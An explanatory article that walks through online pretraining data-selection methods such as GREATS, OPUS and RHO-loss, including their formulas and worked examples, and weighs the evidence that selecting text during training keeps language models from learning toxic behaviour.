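# Choosing Pretraining Data Step by Step to Keep Language Models from Learning Harmful Behaviour: Methods and Evidence

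## Pretraining, data selection and the safety argument

Data selection is the choice of which examples a machine learning model learns from. For large language models, the examples are texts, mostly web pages. The choice matters because the web holds far more text than a developer can use, and a good part of it is spam, repetition or abuse. Developers usually choose the texts once, before training starts. Newer methods choose them during training. At every step, a program scores a small pool of candidate texts by how much the model, in its current state, would gain from each, and the model then learns only from those that score well. The main aim is efficiency, but the safety argument for these methods is that developers don't have to remove toxic patterns that a model never learned.

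### How a language model learns

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as words, parts of words or sometimes single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, repeats this prediction over an enormous body of text and adjusts the model based on how accurate its predictions were. Nobody has to label the text, because each document already contains the correct next token.

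The loss measures how bad the predictions were. For a sequence z of T tokens, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, define it as

L(z; θ) = −(1/T) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

where xᵢ is the i-th token and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. In words, the loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, and a token it was certain of adds nothing. Lower is better. The formula takes no account of what the text is about. A threat and a recipe are both sequences to predict, and a model lowers its loss by getting better at either.

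The gradient shows, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. In each training step, the program draws a batch, a set of sequences that the model processes together, and computes the loss on each sequence. It averages their gradients into a single gradient g, then shifts the parameters from θ to θ − ηg, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. This simplest version is called stochastic gradient descent. Large training runs use optimizers such as AdamW and Muon, which transform the gradient before taking the step. In either case, each text in the batch contributes to the update, and data selection determines which texts contribute.

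Pretraining takes a very large number of steps. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining a model with 501.3 billion parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions, since either can follow a question on a web page.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through stages such as fine-tuning on example answers, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Beam's reinforcement learning ran for four weeks and produced more than 100 million attempts. Some developers, including Reflection AI, add a "midtraining" stage on more specialised data before post-training. Developers also use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. In Reflection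 AI's tests, the finished Beam model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. About one harmful request in nine still gets through, which is one reason to ask whether developers could address the problem earlier in training.

### Harmful text in web data

Most pretraining text comes from web crawls. The largest public one, Common Crawl, contains around 250 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion each month, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024). These are too many pages for people to read, so estimates of how much of the text is harmful rely on samples and automatic labels.

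In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used a prompted GPT-4o model to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. C4 and FineWeb are widely used training sets built by cleaning Common Crawl. The labels separate toxic pages, which promote or assist harm, from topical pages, which discuss it (for example, a news report on a riot or a clinical guide to eating disorders). Toxic pages made up 4.1% of Common Crawl, 2.1% of C4 and 3.9% of FineWeb, while topical pages made up 3.4%, 6.8% and 10.6% respectively. The cleaned sets had much less toxic sexual material than Common Crawl, but pages encouraging self-harm were more common in FineWeb (1.6%) than in Common Crawl (0.9%).

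These figures are approximate. On a set of pages labelled by experts, the prompt identified 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. The definition of "toxic" is also broad, covering fraud guides and health misinformation as well as hatred.

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) found similar rates using a different tool to measure toxicity. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, they reported that 4.3% of the documents used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, were toxic, as were 2.1% of those in an open replica of the corpus. At these rates, a billion pages would contain between 20 and 45 million toxic ones. Although OpenAI had blocked a list of offensive Reddit communities when it collected GPT-2's training data, at least 40,000 of the documents had also circulated on a forum that Reddit later quarantined.

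### Measuring toxicity

Toxicity is the degree to which a text is hateful, insulting or threatening. Researchers nearly always measure it with an automatic classifier, and for most of the past decade that classifier was Perspective API, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. By Jigsaw's definition, a comment is toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive others out of the conversation. The service scores short texts from 0 to 1, and researchers often count scores of 0.5 or higher as toxic.

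RealToxicityPrompts uses these scores to test language models. Gehman and colleagues drew 25,000 sentences from each of four bands of toxicity, 100,000 in all, cut each sentence in half, and used the first half as a prompt. A model continues each prompt 25 times, and Perspective scores the continuations. The test measures the toxicity of each prompt's worst continuation, averaged across prompts, and the share of prompts for which at least one continuation reaches 0.5. For GPT-2, a base model, at least one of the 25 continuations reached that threshold for 88% of toxic prompts and even for 48% of non-toxic ones.

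Perspective relies heavily on swearwords and slurs, so it misses hatred expressed in polite language. To address this gap, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built *ToxiGen*, a dataset of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups written by the language model GPT-3. About half are toxic and half benign, and 98.2% contain no profanity or slurs. The dataset is used mainly to test and improve classifiers. Several classifiers in use at the time, including Perspective, rated demeaning stereotypes as harmless and flagged benign sentences because they named a minority.

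The limits of these measures affect almost every result on toxicity. Perspective found only 51% of the toxic pages in Mendu and colleagues' expert-labelled set of web pages, though it was never built to detect some of what it missed. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service and lists further faults. Perspective ignores who is speaking to whom, and it over-flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs. Jigsaw also retrained it without notice, so scores from different years are not comparable. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Gehman and colleagues read a score as a probability of toxicity, but Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic, unlike any real corpus.

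Their most serious worry here is circularity. Developers have used Perspective to filter training data and then to grade the resulting models, in which case the grades can't be used to find the filter's mistakes. Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to rescore old results.

### Filters, mixtures and online selection

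Albalak and colleagues list five common aims of data selection, only one of which is reducing bias and toxicity. They break every selection method into two parts. A utility function gives each text a number, and a selection mechanism turns that number into a decision about whether to include the text. Methods differ considerably in when they compute the number and what it depends on.

A static filter is a rule or classifier that a developer applies once, before training, so its decision on a document doesn't change as training proceeds. It scores each document and removes those on the wrong side of a threshold. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a typical one to remove biology that could help with weapons. It flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list of suspect terms, and a small classifier then determines which of those to remove. A stricter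 variant skips the classifier and removes everything flagged, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

A fixed mixture sets the proportion of training data that comes from each source. The Pile, an open training set, is 24% web text, 9% Wikipedia and 4% code from GitHub. Training picks a source according to these proportions and then a random document from it, so a hateful web page and a helpful one have the same chance of being chosen. Some methods adjust the proportions during training but still treat all documents from one source alike.

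Online selection means choosing individual texts during training, using the current model. In the general scheme that Wang and colleagues describe, the program draws a candidate buffer of N texts from the training stream at step t and gives each a score that depends on the model's current parameters. It then keeps a fraction ρ of the texts and updates the model on only those. With a buffer of 64 and ρ = 0.5, for example, it keeps 32. Each update changes the parameters, so the scores change from step to step. The program can keep the highest-scoring texts, or it can sample at random with higher-scoring texts more likely to be chosen, as in *OptiSelect* (2026).

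The most important score here is the utility score, which estimates how much the loss on a proxy set would fall if the model took one training step on a candidate text. A proxy set is a small collection of texts that represents what the model should become good at. To test whether the scoring helps, researchers compare the run with a random baseline, which is the same training on randomly sampled texts.

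Suppose the stream contains a clear introduction to fractions. A static filter for quality would keep it, and a mixture would treat it like any other page from its source. Online selection might take it early on, when the model predicts arithmetic badly, and pass over a similar page much later because the model has little left to learn from it. A developer can easily combine the three approaches by filtering a corpus, fixing the proportions of its sources and then selecting online from what remains.

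### Harmful propensity and dangerous knowledge

"Harmful" covers two properties of a model that are easily confused. A harmful propensity is a tendency to behave badly, such as producing abuse or complying with dangerous requests. Dangerous knowledge consists of facts or skills that would help someone cause serious harm, whether or not the model tends to share them. A model trained only on insults would have a harmful propensity but no dangerous knowledge. A polite model trained on the whole virology literature has dangerous knowledge even if it refuses to discuss weapons, and someone who gets past the refusal can obtain that knowledge.

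RealToxicityPrompts measures what a model tends to write, while O'Brien and colleagues test what a model knows, using multiple-choice biology questions that experts chose as a stand-in for weapons-related expertise.

Researchers who filter data increasingly distinguish dangerous capabilities from misaligned tendencies. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) addresses capabilities and treats filtering against misaligned tendencies as a separate direction. Filtering may also affect the two differently. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) mentions emerging evidence that removing material from pretraining data may do more against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against offensive text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower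 behaviours. Both statements concern filtering before training. They are a reason to be cautious about calling a model "safer" because of data selection without specifying in which respect. The safety argument for online selection is mainly about tendencies.

### The safety argument

The conference version of *OPUS*, which proposes an online selection method built on the utility score, also reports that this score can flag toxic documents in a contaminated corpus so that developers can remove them before training. That is a static use of the score. The wider argument is that selecting text by usefulness at every step of pretraining would keep harmful behaviour from forming in the first place. It needs four premises:

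1. Selecting the most useful text at each step trains a better model than random sampling does.
2. The scores that drive the selection reject harmful text.
3. Harmful behaviour is easier to avoid learning than to remove.
4. A model that has not seen harmful text is safer after post-training.

The first premise gives developers a reason to adopt the method, since scoring takes computation and they could sample at random instead. The second connects usefulness to harm. A utility score measures the expected fall in loss on the proxy set and has no separate term for toxicity, so any rejection of abuse must be a by-product of that measurement. The third compares two ways of producing a well-behaved model. It goes back at least to Gehman and colleagues, who asked whether a language model can ever fully "forget" toxic text it has learned from. The fourth is about the finished assistant, which is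 what most people use.

Any of these premises could hold while the others fail, so each needs its own evidence. Selecting data by a score might produce an excellent model but still admit insults, if training on them improved results on the proxy set. Prevention might work better than removal, but an ordinary static filter might prevent harm better than online selection does. Or the base model might start out less harmful but lose that advantage because post-training makes filtered and unfiltered models behave much the same. The following sections examine the premises in turn. Most experiments on harm use static filters or fine-tuning, so whether each result applies to online selection during pretraining has to be considered separately.

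## Scoring a text by how much one training step on it would help

The safety argument depends on the utility score. *GREATS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) derived the score and used it mainly for fine-tuning. In February 2026, OPUS, by a different team whose first author is also called Wang, adapted it to pretraining. Both methods derive the same short formula from the same definition, but they differ in the formula's inputs and in how they use the scores to choose texts.

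### From the definition to a formula

The most direct way to find out how useful a text is would be to train on it for one step and see what happens to the loss on the proxy set. Call that loss L and the model's current parameters θ. If one step on a set of texts S moves the parameters from θ to θ′, the utility of S is the loss before the step minus the loss after it:

U(S) = L(θ) − L(θ′)

A positive number means that the step helped.

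The program fills the batch one text at a time, so it needs to know how much one more text, z, would add to those it has already chosen. Let u be the update that z contributes, so that training on z moves the parameters by −ηu, where η is the learning rate. In stochastic gradient descent, u is the gradient of the loss on z. Let G be the sum of the updates from the texts already chosen. Those texts would take the model to θ − ηG, and z would take it on to θ − ηG − ηu. The gain from z is therefore

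U(z) = L(θ − ηG) − L(θ − ηG − ηu)

Measuring this benefit directly would be far too slow. To keep 16 of 32 candidates, the program would have to try 32 steps for its first choice, 31 for its second and so on, for a total of 392 trial steps for every real training step.

A Taylor expansion replaces the trials with a calculation. Over a short distance, a smooth function changes by roughly its slope times the distance. For a loss with many parameters, the slope is the gradient, and the multiplication becomes a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists of numbers and adds up the results. Since z moves the parameters by −ηu, the first-order expansion gives

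U(z) ≈ η u · ∇L(θ − ηG)

where ∇L(θ − ηG) is the gradient of the proxy loss at the point to which the chosen texts would take the model. That point moves whenever another text joins the batch, and computing the gradient afresh each time would require another pass over the proxy texts. A second Taylor expansion estimates it from g, the proxy gradient at the current parameters:

∇L(θ − ηG) ≈ g − ηHG

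H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every parameter. It describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. For a model with a billion parameters it would have a billion billion entries, so both methods replace it with the identity matrix, which leaves G as it is. Putting the pieces together gives the score:

U(z) ≈ η u·g − η² u·G

### Usefulness and redundancy

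The first term, η u·g, measures usefulness. It is positive if a step on the candidate would lower the proxy loss, negative if it would raise the loss, and zero if the two directions are perpendicular. Its magnitude grows with the length of u, so a text that would change the model a great deal gets a high score if the change lowers the proxy loss and a very low one if it raises it. Researchers had proposed this term before GREATS, under the name TracIn, as a measure of a training example's importance.

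The second term, η² u·G, measures redundancy, the overlap between a candidate's update and the updates already chosen. Two copies of the same page are equally useful on their own, but once the model has learned from one, the other helps less. Subtracting the overlap lowers the second copy's score.

This example uses invented numbers to show how both terms affect the score. Suppose a model has two parameters, with η = 0.5 and a proxy gradient of g = (2, 1), so the first parameter affects the proxy loss twice as strongly as the second. The buffer holds four candidates.

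| Candidate | Update u | First score | Score after B is taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | (2, 0.2) | 2.1 | – |
| C | (0, 2.4) | 1.2 | 1.08 |
| D | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | −0.05 |

G is zero for the first choice, so only usefulness counts. A scores 0.5 × (2 × 2 + 0 × 1) = 2.0, and B scores slightly more because it also moves the second parameter a little. If the program picks the text with the highest score, it picks B.

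G is now (2, 0.2), and the estimated proxy gradient falls from (2, 1) to (1, 0.9). Choosing B has halved the gradient's first component and barely changed the second. A, which is nearly a copy of B, loses half its score. C affects only the second parameter and loses just 0.12, so it now scores higher than A, although A scored much higher at the start.

D's score rises from −0.5 to −0.05 because D's push on the first parameter in the wrong direction matters less once B has moved that parameter so far in the right one. The redundancy term favours texts that differ from those already chosen, however they differ. It can raise the score of an unusual page on chemistry, but also that of an abusive page in a batch of polite ones, if its update points away from theirs.

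### What the approximations leave out

By definition, the score measures only the effect of a single training step. A page of basic grammar might make thousands of later pages easier to learn from, but that benefit does not raise its score. The score also omits any damage that appears only after many steps. Computing the formula more accurately would not help, because the limit is in the definition.

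The first-order expansion drops a term for the candidate's own update, ½η² u·Hu, which accounts for the overshoot a long step can cause. In the example, with the identity in place of H, including this term would lower A's score by 0.5 and C's by 0.72. A would then score 0.5 and C 0.36 in the second round, so dropping the term changes which text is selected. For a proxy loss with exactly this gradient and curvature, A and B together lower the loss by 2.095, compared with 1.955 for B and C.

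Real learning rates are much smaller than 0.5, which makes the error smaller but also weakens the redundancy term. In the OPUS experiments with GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the base learning rates were 0.002 for AdamW and 0.01 for Muon. With η = 0.01 in the example, taking B would lower A's score by only 1%, and A would stay well ahead of C. In a real run, the strength of the redundancy term also depends on how large the updates are and how many texts the program has already chosen.

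Replacing the Hessian with the identity is the crudest step. Wang, Wu and colleagues defend it by arguing that the largest entries of a Hessian often lie on its diagonal, especially when training is close to a minimum, and that other work on optimization makes the same substitution. But using the identity also means assuming that every diagonal entry equals one, so that the loss curves equally in every direction. Even when the diagonal dominates, its entries can differ widely.

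They also tested the expansion itself. At step 3,500 of a GPT-2 training run, they sampled different sets of texts and compared the predicted change in validation loss with the change after an actual step. The usefulness term alone tracked the real change, and adding the Hessian term improved the match substantially. This test used the Hessian, but the fast version of the method replaces it with the identity. The results therefore support the general approach but don't show how much accuracy the replacement loses.

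### GREATS: raw gradients and a greedy choice

GREATS stands for "GREedy Approximation Taylor Selection". It uses each candidate's raw gradient as its update u. At each training step, it computes η u·g for every candidate and takes the text with the highest score. It then subtracts η² times the overlap with that text from every remaining score and takes the new highest. It repeats this until the batch is full, which in the paper's experiments is when it has taken half of the candidates.

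This greedy procedure doesn't necessarily find the best combination, but checking every combination is impractical because there are more than 600 million ways to choose 16 texts from 32. Greedy selection has a well-known guarantee on the quality of its result for problems where adding an item never reduces the total value and each item's benefit shrinks as the set grows. Utility doesn't meet the first condition, since adding a text like D can make the batch worse.

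GREATS uses a handful of examples from the task the model should learn as its target. Three of its four main set-ups were fine-tuning runs. One of these used five validation examples from MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, to guide the training of Llama-2-7B. The fourth set-up was a pretraining run with a small GPT-2 model and 16 validation texts from the same web corpus as the training data.

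Computing a separate gradient for each candidate would make this very slow. GREATS avoids it with a shortcut that later papers call the ghost technique, because the program never builds the gradients whose dot products it computes. The shortcut relies on the structure of linear layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters. Such a layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers a, by a matrix of weights. During training, an error signal b comes back to the layer's output. For a single token, the gradient for the weight in row i and column j is aᵢ × bⱼ, so the whole gradient follows from the two short lists. The dot product of two such gradients then simplifies:

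(a₁ ⊗ b₁) · (a₂ ⊗ b₂) = (a₁ · a₂) × (b₁ · b₂)

where ⊗ stands for the table of all products of the entries of two lists. The largest weight matrices in GPT-2 XL have about 10.24 million entries (1,600 by 6,400). Multiplying two gradients of that size entry by entry takes 10.24 million multiplications, while the right-hand side takes about 8,000.

The gradient of a text is a sum over all its tokens, so the program has to compare every token of one text with every token of the other. According to *GREATS*, this still saves memory when 2T² is smaller than the number of weights in the matrix, where T is the number of tokens. For a matrix of 10.24 million weights, the limit is about 2,260 tokens.

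The program already has a and b for every text from its normal training pass. If it puts the validation examples in the same batch as the candidates, one pass supplies everything needed for the scores, and it can reuse the results for the real update. In the pretraining run, ordinary training processed 76.2 texts per second, GREATS with the shortcut 71.3, and GREATS without it 4.2. A later fine-tuning comparison, *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026), reports an overhead of 8.6% for selection with GREATS.

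The score keeps out only some bad examples. In the same comparison, Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on data in which 20% of the responses were corrupted, and 9.8% of the examples that GREATS selected were corrupted. Selection therefore only roughly halved their share, even though the greedy rule always takes the example with the highest score. These were faulty answers in fine-tuning data, which differ from abusive web pages in pretraining data.

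### OPUS: scoring the step that the optimizer takes

GREATS scores candidates as if training used stochastic gradient descent, although large runs use AdamW or Muon. Wang, Wu and colleagues list this as a limitation but found that the simpler score still worked well in practice. Wang and colleagues designed OPUS ("Optimizer-induced Projected Utility Selection") to remove this mismatch, and presented it in a talk at ICML 2026.

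AdamW keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each parameter. It divides each parameter's step by the square root of that average, so parameters with large gradients take relatively smaller steps. This rescaling can change the sign of a text's score. In an invented example, a candidate text has gradient (1, 1) and the proxy gradient is (2, −1). Their dot product is 1, so GREATS would score the text as useful. But if recent gradients have typically had size 10 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second, AdamW turns (1, 1) into (0.1, 10). The dot product becomes −9.8, which means that the step the model would actually take makes the proxy loss worse.

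Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole, so the change to one parameter depends on the gradients of others in the matrix, whereas AdamW rescales each parameter's update separately. Muon averages recent gradients into a matrix and then applies Newton–Schulz iteration, which evens out the strengths of that matrix's independent directions so that a few strong ones don't dominate the step. In the OPUS experiments that used Muon, it updated the matrices inside the model's main blocks, and AdamW updated everything else.

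OPUS keeps the formula U(z) ≈ η u·g − η² u·G but changes u to each candidate's gradient after the optimizer has transformed it. OPUS does not transform the proxy gradient g, because g describes the slope of the loss and u describes the movement along it.

Computing u exactly would require running the optimizer separately for each possible batch, so OPUS freezes the optimizer's state at the start of the step. For AdamW, it uses the running averages from previous steps and ignores the small change that the new texts would make to them. For Muon, it builds the Newton–Schulz transformation once from a reference direction and applies it to every candidate. Freezing the state also makes the updates additive, which the formula needs because G is a sum. Muon's actual step on two texts together is not the sum of its steps on each. OPUS leaves momentum, the part of each optimizer's step that comes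 from earlier batches, out of the scores because it is the same for every candidate.

### Building the proxy set

The quality of the score depends on the target used to compute g. Wang and colleagues want a model that does well on standard tests, and they considered two simple targets: the test questions and a random sample of web pages. The questions look very different from web pages and produce noisy gradients. The random sample gives steadier gradients but has no particular connection to the tests. They therefore use Bench-Proxy, which searches the pretraining corpus for pages that resemble the questions.

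First, a separate model, the text encoder Arctic-Embed-L v2, turns every benchmark question and every candidate page into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each page's relevance is its similarity to the question it most resembles, so a page can rank highly by matching a single question. The program takes the most relevant pages until it has 30 million tokens, about 0.001% of the 3-trillion-token pool from which the GPT-2 models drew their training text. At each training step, it draws a small batch from this collection (eight texts in the GPT-2 runs) and computes g from it.

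OPUS treats a text as useful if it helps the model predict web pages that resemble benchmark questions. The main benchmarks cover school and university subjects, commonsense reasoning and language understanding, but not how a model treats people. The search for these pages ranks them by similarity alone, so a hostile page that closely resembled a test question could become part of the target.

A model may also get better at predicting such pages without getting better at answering the questions. Wang, Wu and colleagues had already warned in *GREATS* that a lower validation loss may not translate into better performance on a task, and that the task improvements they saw were often small. Using retrieved pages as a proxy adds another step between the score and the ability the developer cares about.

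### Keeping the cost down

The ghost shortcut relies on the simple structure of a raw gradient. AdamW breaks that structure by dividing every entry by a different number, and Muon breaks it by mixing entries. OPUS therefore collects a and b as GREATS does, but compresses each transformed update before comparing it with the others.

The compression method, CountSketch, randomly assigns each entry of a long list to one of m buckets and gives it a random sign, plus or minus. Each bucket stores the sum of its signed entries. If the program uses the same buckets and signs for two lists, the dot product of their compressed versions equals the original dot product on average. Entries that share a bucket introduce errors, and the random signs make these cancel out over many cases, though any single score can still be somewhat off.

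Compressing a gradient of 10.24 million entries to m = 8,192 entries shrinks it by a factor of 1,250. The program compresses the update for each layer separately, computes the dot products in compressed form and adds them up across layers. A direct implementation of online scoring made training about 3.5 times slower. With both techniques, pretraining GPT-2 XL took 2,083 minutes, about 5% more than the 1,985 minutes for random sampling.

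Some of the saving also comes from scoring only 512 tokens of each candidate. If OPUS selects the candidate, the model trains on the whole sequence. Sequences were 6,144 tokens long for GPT-2 XL and 24,576 for the smaller GPT-2 Large, so the score is based on about 8% of each sequence for GPT-2 XL and 2% for GPT-2 Large. A sequence that long can hold several web pages, and abuse outside the scored part doesn't affect whether OPUS selects the sequence.

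In the GPT-2 set-up, the buffer holds 32 sequences and the program keeps half. The paper's description of the runs gives this buffer size and leaves compression off unless stated otherwise, but its section on settings recommends a buffer of 64 and compression to 8,192 numbers.

### Drawing texts at random, weighted by score

Instead of always taking the highest score, as GREATS does, OPUS draws texts at random. The probability of drawing text z next is proportional to

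exp(U(z)/τ)

where the temperature τ controls how much the scores matter. After each draw, the program adds the chosen text's update to G, recalculates the remaining scores and draws again, until it has filled the batch.

Wang and colleagues say OPUS doesn't always take the top-scoring texts because the scores are noisy. The proxy gradient comes from a few texts, and a different few would give a somewhat different ranking. Always taking the top scores relies completely on that ranking and can fill the batch with overlapping texts. In their tests, a greedy version of OPUS that did this was only slightly better than random sampling.

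At their recommended temperature, τ = 0.9, the chances of being drawn first in the example are 39% for A, 43% for B, 16% for C and 2% for D. If B comes first, the chances for the second draw are 42% for A, 45% for C and 13% for D. Over both draws, counting all possible orders, D still has about a 13% chance of ending up in the batch despite its low score, compared with 50% if two of the four texts were sampled at random.

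The temperature changes these odds considerably. At τ = 0.1, the first draw is almost always A or B and practically never D. At τ = 10, the scores hardly matter, and D has a 21% chance of being drawn first, close to the 25% of an even draw.

Like GREATS, the program also keeps a fixed share of each buffer, regardless of the texts' quality. If 20 of 32 texts were abusive and the program ranked them all at the bottom, a batch of 16 would still contain four of them. A static filter with a threshold can reject every text it receives, whereas these methods only compare texts with others in the same buffer.

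It is harder to tell how strongly OPUS prefers useful texts in practice. Wang and colleagues list the scores for one buffer of 32 texts, which range from 0.0033, for a film review, to 0.0059, for a guide to air-conditioning filters. All are positive, so by this estimate every text would have helped. But the differences are so small that, with τ = 0.9, the formula makes the highest-scoring text only 0.3% more likely than the lowest-scoring one to be drawn first. OPUS kept a list of wedding venues that had the second-lowest score and rejected an origami guide that had the second-highest. The 16 texts it kept had a slightly lower average score (0.00424) than the 16 it rejected (0.00438).

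These figures come from only one buffer, so they are weak evidence. The code may also rescale the scores before sampling, although the published algorithm includes no such step, and in that case the preference for useful texts could be much stronger than the figures imply. Without rescaling, the selection in this buffer was close to random, and the utility score would be unlikely to explain the better benchmark results that OPUS reports.

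## Other rules for choosing data during training

GREATS and OPUS need gradient information about every candidate text, so both use shortcuts to keep the computation manageable. Other methods use signals that take less compute, such as the model's current loss, the gap between its loss and another model's, or a small model's prediction of how much a text would help. Each signal relies on a different assumption about what makes a text worth learning from, and that assumption affects how the method treats harmful text.

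This section uses three imagined texts to compare the methods: a page of random characters, a crude insult that the model already predicts well, and a fluent hateful essay. The losses below are invented, and all claims about these texts are inferred from the formulas, not from experiments.

| Text | Model in training | Reference model trained on ordinary web text | Reference model trained on curated text |
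|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Crude insult | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Hateful essay | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

A loss of 0.6 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 55%, and a loss of 6.0 means a probability of about 0.25%. Training cannot make random characters predictable, so all three models do equally badly on them.

### Highest current loss

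The simplest rule keeps the candidate texts with the highest current loss. It assumes that a model has the most to learn from the texts it predicts worst, which is false for texts that are inherently unpredictable.

Choosing the examples with the highest loss can work badly when some labels are wrong. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after giving 10% of the images random labels. Random sampling reached 85% accuracy, while choosing the highest-loss images reached only 28%. The rule kept selecting mislabelled images because their loss stayed high.

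Of the three texts, this rule would select the random characters first, then the essay, then the insult. The insult has a low loss because the model already gives its words a high probability. Skipping it therefore does little for safety, since the model has learned the pattern by the time the rule starts to reject it.

### Excess loss over a reference model

Mindermann and colleagues proposed RHO-loss to avoid this problem. It subtracts the loss of a second model, the reference model, from the current loss:

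score(z) = L(z; current model) − L(z; reference model)

A high score means that the current model predicts the text badly but another model predicts it well. Random noise scores low because both models have a high loss on it, and text that the current model has already learned scores low because that model's loss is small.

The formula comes from the same goal as the utility score, which is to find the text that would most improve predictions on held-out data. Let D be the data used so far, H the held-out set and z a candidate. Bayes' rule gives

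log p(H | D, z) − log p(H | D) = log p(z | D, H) − log p(z | D)

The left side of the equation is how much learning from a candidate z would help an ideal learner predict the held-out set H, and the right side is how much learning from H would help it predict z. Since the two are equal, the program can train a model on H and measure how well that model predicts each candidate, instead of training on each candidate and testing the result.

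This equality holds for exact Bayesian inference, which is impossible for neural networks. RHO-loss therefore approximates it with ordinary training and a reference model, often a smaller network, trained only on H. On handwritten digits, the resulting ranking of candidates had a correlation of 0.51 (1 would mean an identical order) with the ranking from the most faithful version the researchers could run. RHO-loss still needed on average 18 times fewer training steps than random sampling to reach the same accuracy on Clothing-1M, a million web images of clothes with many wrong labels. The experiments covered images and two small text-classification tasks, but not language-model pretraining.

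With a reference model trained on ordinary web text, the random characters score 0, the insult −0.3 and the essay 0.5, so RHO-loss selects the essay. RHO-loss assumes that the held-out set comes from the same source as the training data. The held-out set therefore contains a similar proportion of hateful essays, and RHO-loss treats them as both learnable and worth learning.

With a reference model trained on curated text, the essay scores −0.3 and the insult −1.9. Changing the reference data reversed the decision on the essay, even though the formula stayed the same. Similarly, Mindermann and colleagues propose in their ethics statement investigating whether an unbiased held-out set could counteract bias in the training data.

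In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) applied the same subtraction to single tokens and used a curated reference set. The model reads the whole text, but only the tokens with the highest excess loss count towards the update. These were the top 60% for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and the top 70% for one with 7 billion. Lin and colleagues chose to select single tokens after tracking the loss on individual tokens through 15 billion tokens of ordinary training on mathematical web pages. The loss fell noticeably for only 26% of the tokens. It was low throughout for 51%, stayed high for 11% and rose for 12%.

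Lin and colleagues tested the method in continued pretraining, the further training of an existing base model. After training on mathematical pages, the smaller model averaged 38.1% accuracy across nine tests, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training, and the larger model averaged 66.2%, compared with 55.8%. Some of that gain may come from the 500 million tokens of high-quality mathematics used to train the reference model, which ordinary training did not use. Without such reference data, the average improvement was at most 3.3%.

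If the program scored tokens separately, it would tend to train on the hateful essay's connecting prose and leave out the slurs, because a curated reference model predicts ordinary grammar well but slurs badly. This would help less if the essay's argument were written in polite, common words, because the reference model would predict few of its tokens badly. The insult's tokens would score low, as before. The random characters would score near zero, but the program might still select some, because it has to fill a quota of 60% or 70% however few tokens the model could still learn much from.

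### Learned predictions of influence

*MATES* (Yu, Das and Xiong, 2024) measures the effect of a sample of texts directly and trains a small model to predict it for the rest. It trains the current model for one step on each sampled text and records how much the loss on a reference set changes. It then fine-tunes the small model, BERT-base, to predict that change from the text alone. BERT-base scores the whole corpus, and *MATES* draws the next stage's training data at random, with higher-scoring texts more likely to be chosen.

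MATES repeats this every 10,000 steps, keeping 20% of the data each time. It is a compromise between a static filter and online selection, because the scores are updated as the model trains but can be up to 10,000 steps out of date. In pretraining on C4, it raised average accuracy across nine tests from 44.5% to 45.8% for a model with 410 million parameters and from 46.4% to 47.5% for one with 1 billion. For the same number of training tokens, it used 28% more computation than random sampling for the smaller model and 13% more for the larger one.

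The method assumes that each text's effect is independent of the others. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, found that this assumption breaks down after about a hundred texts, fewer than a modern training batch contains. Their method, Group-MATES, measures the effect of training on pairs. If a and b are the predicted effects of two texts and s is their similarity, from −1 to 1, the formula at its starting settings is

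effect of the pair = a + (1 − s) · b

A text counts in full if it is unrelated (s = 0) and adds nothing if it is an exact copy (s = 1). This lowers the value of repeated material, as the redundancy term does in GREATS and OPUS. The program then adjusts the settings to fit the measured pairs.

A model with 412 million parameters trained on data that Group-MATES selected from an already heavily filtered web corpus scored 10% higher on a set of 22 tasks than one trained on randomly sampled data. With 1.4 billion parameters, the gain was only 4%. Selection accounted for 12% of all computation in the smaller run and 7% in the larger.

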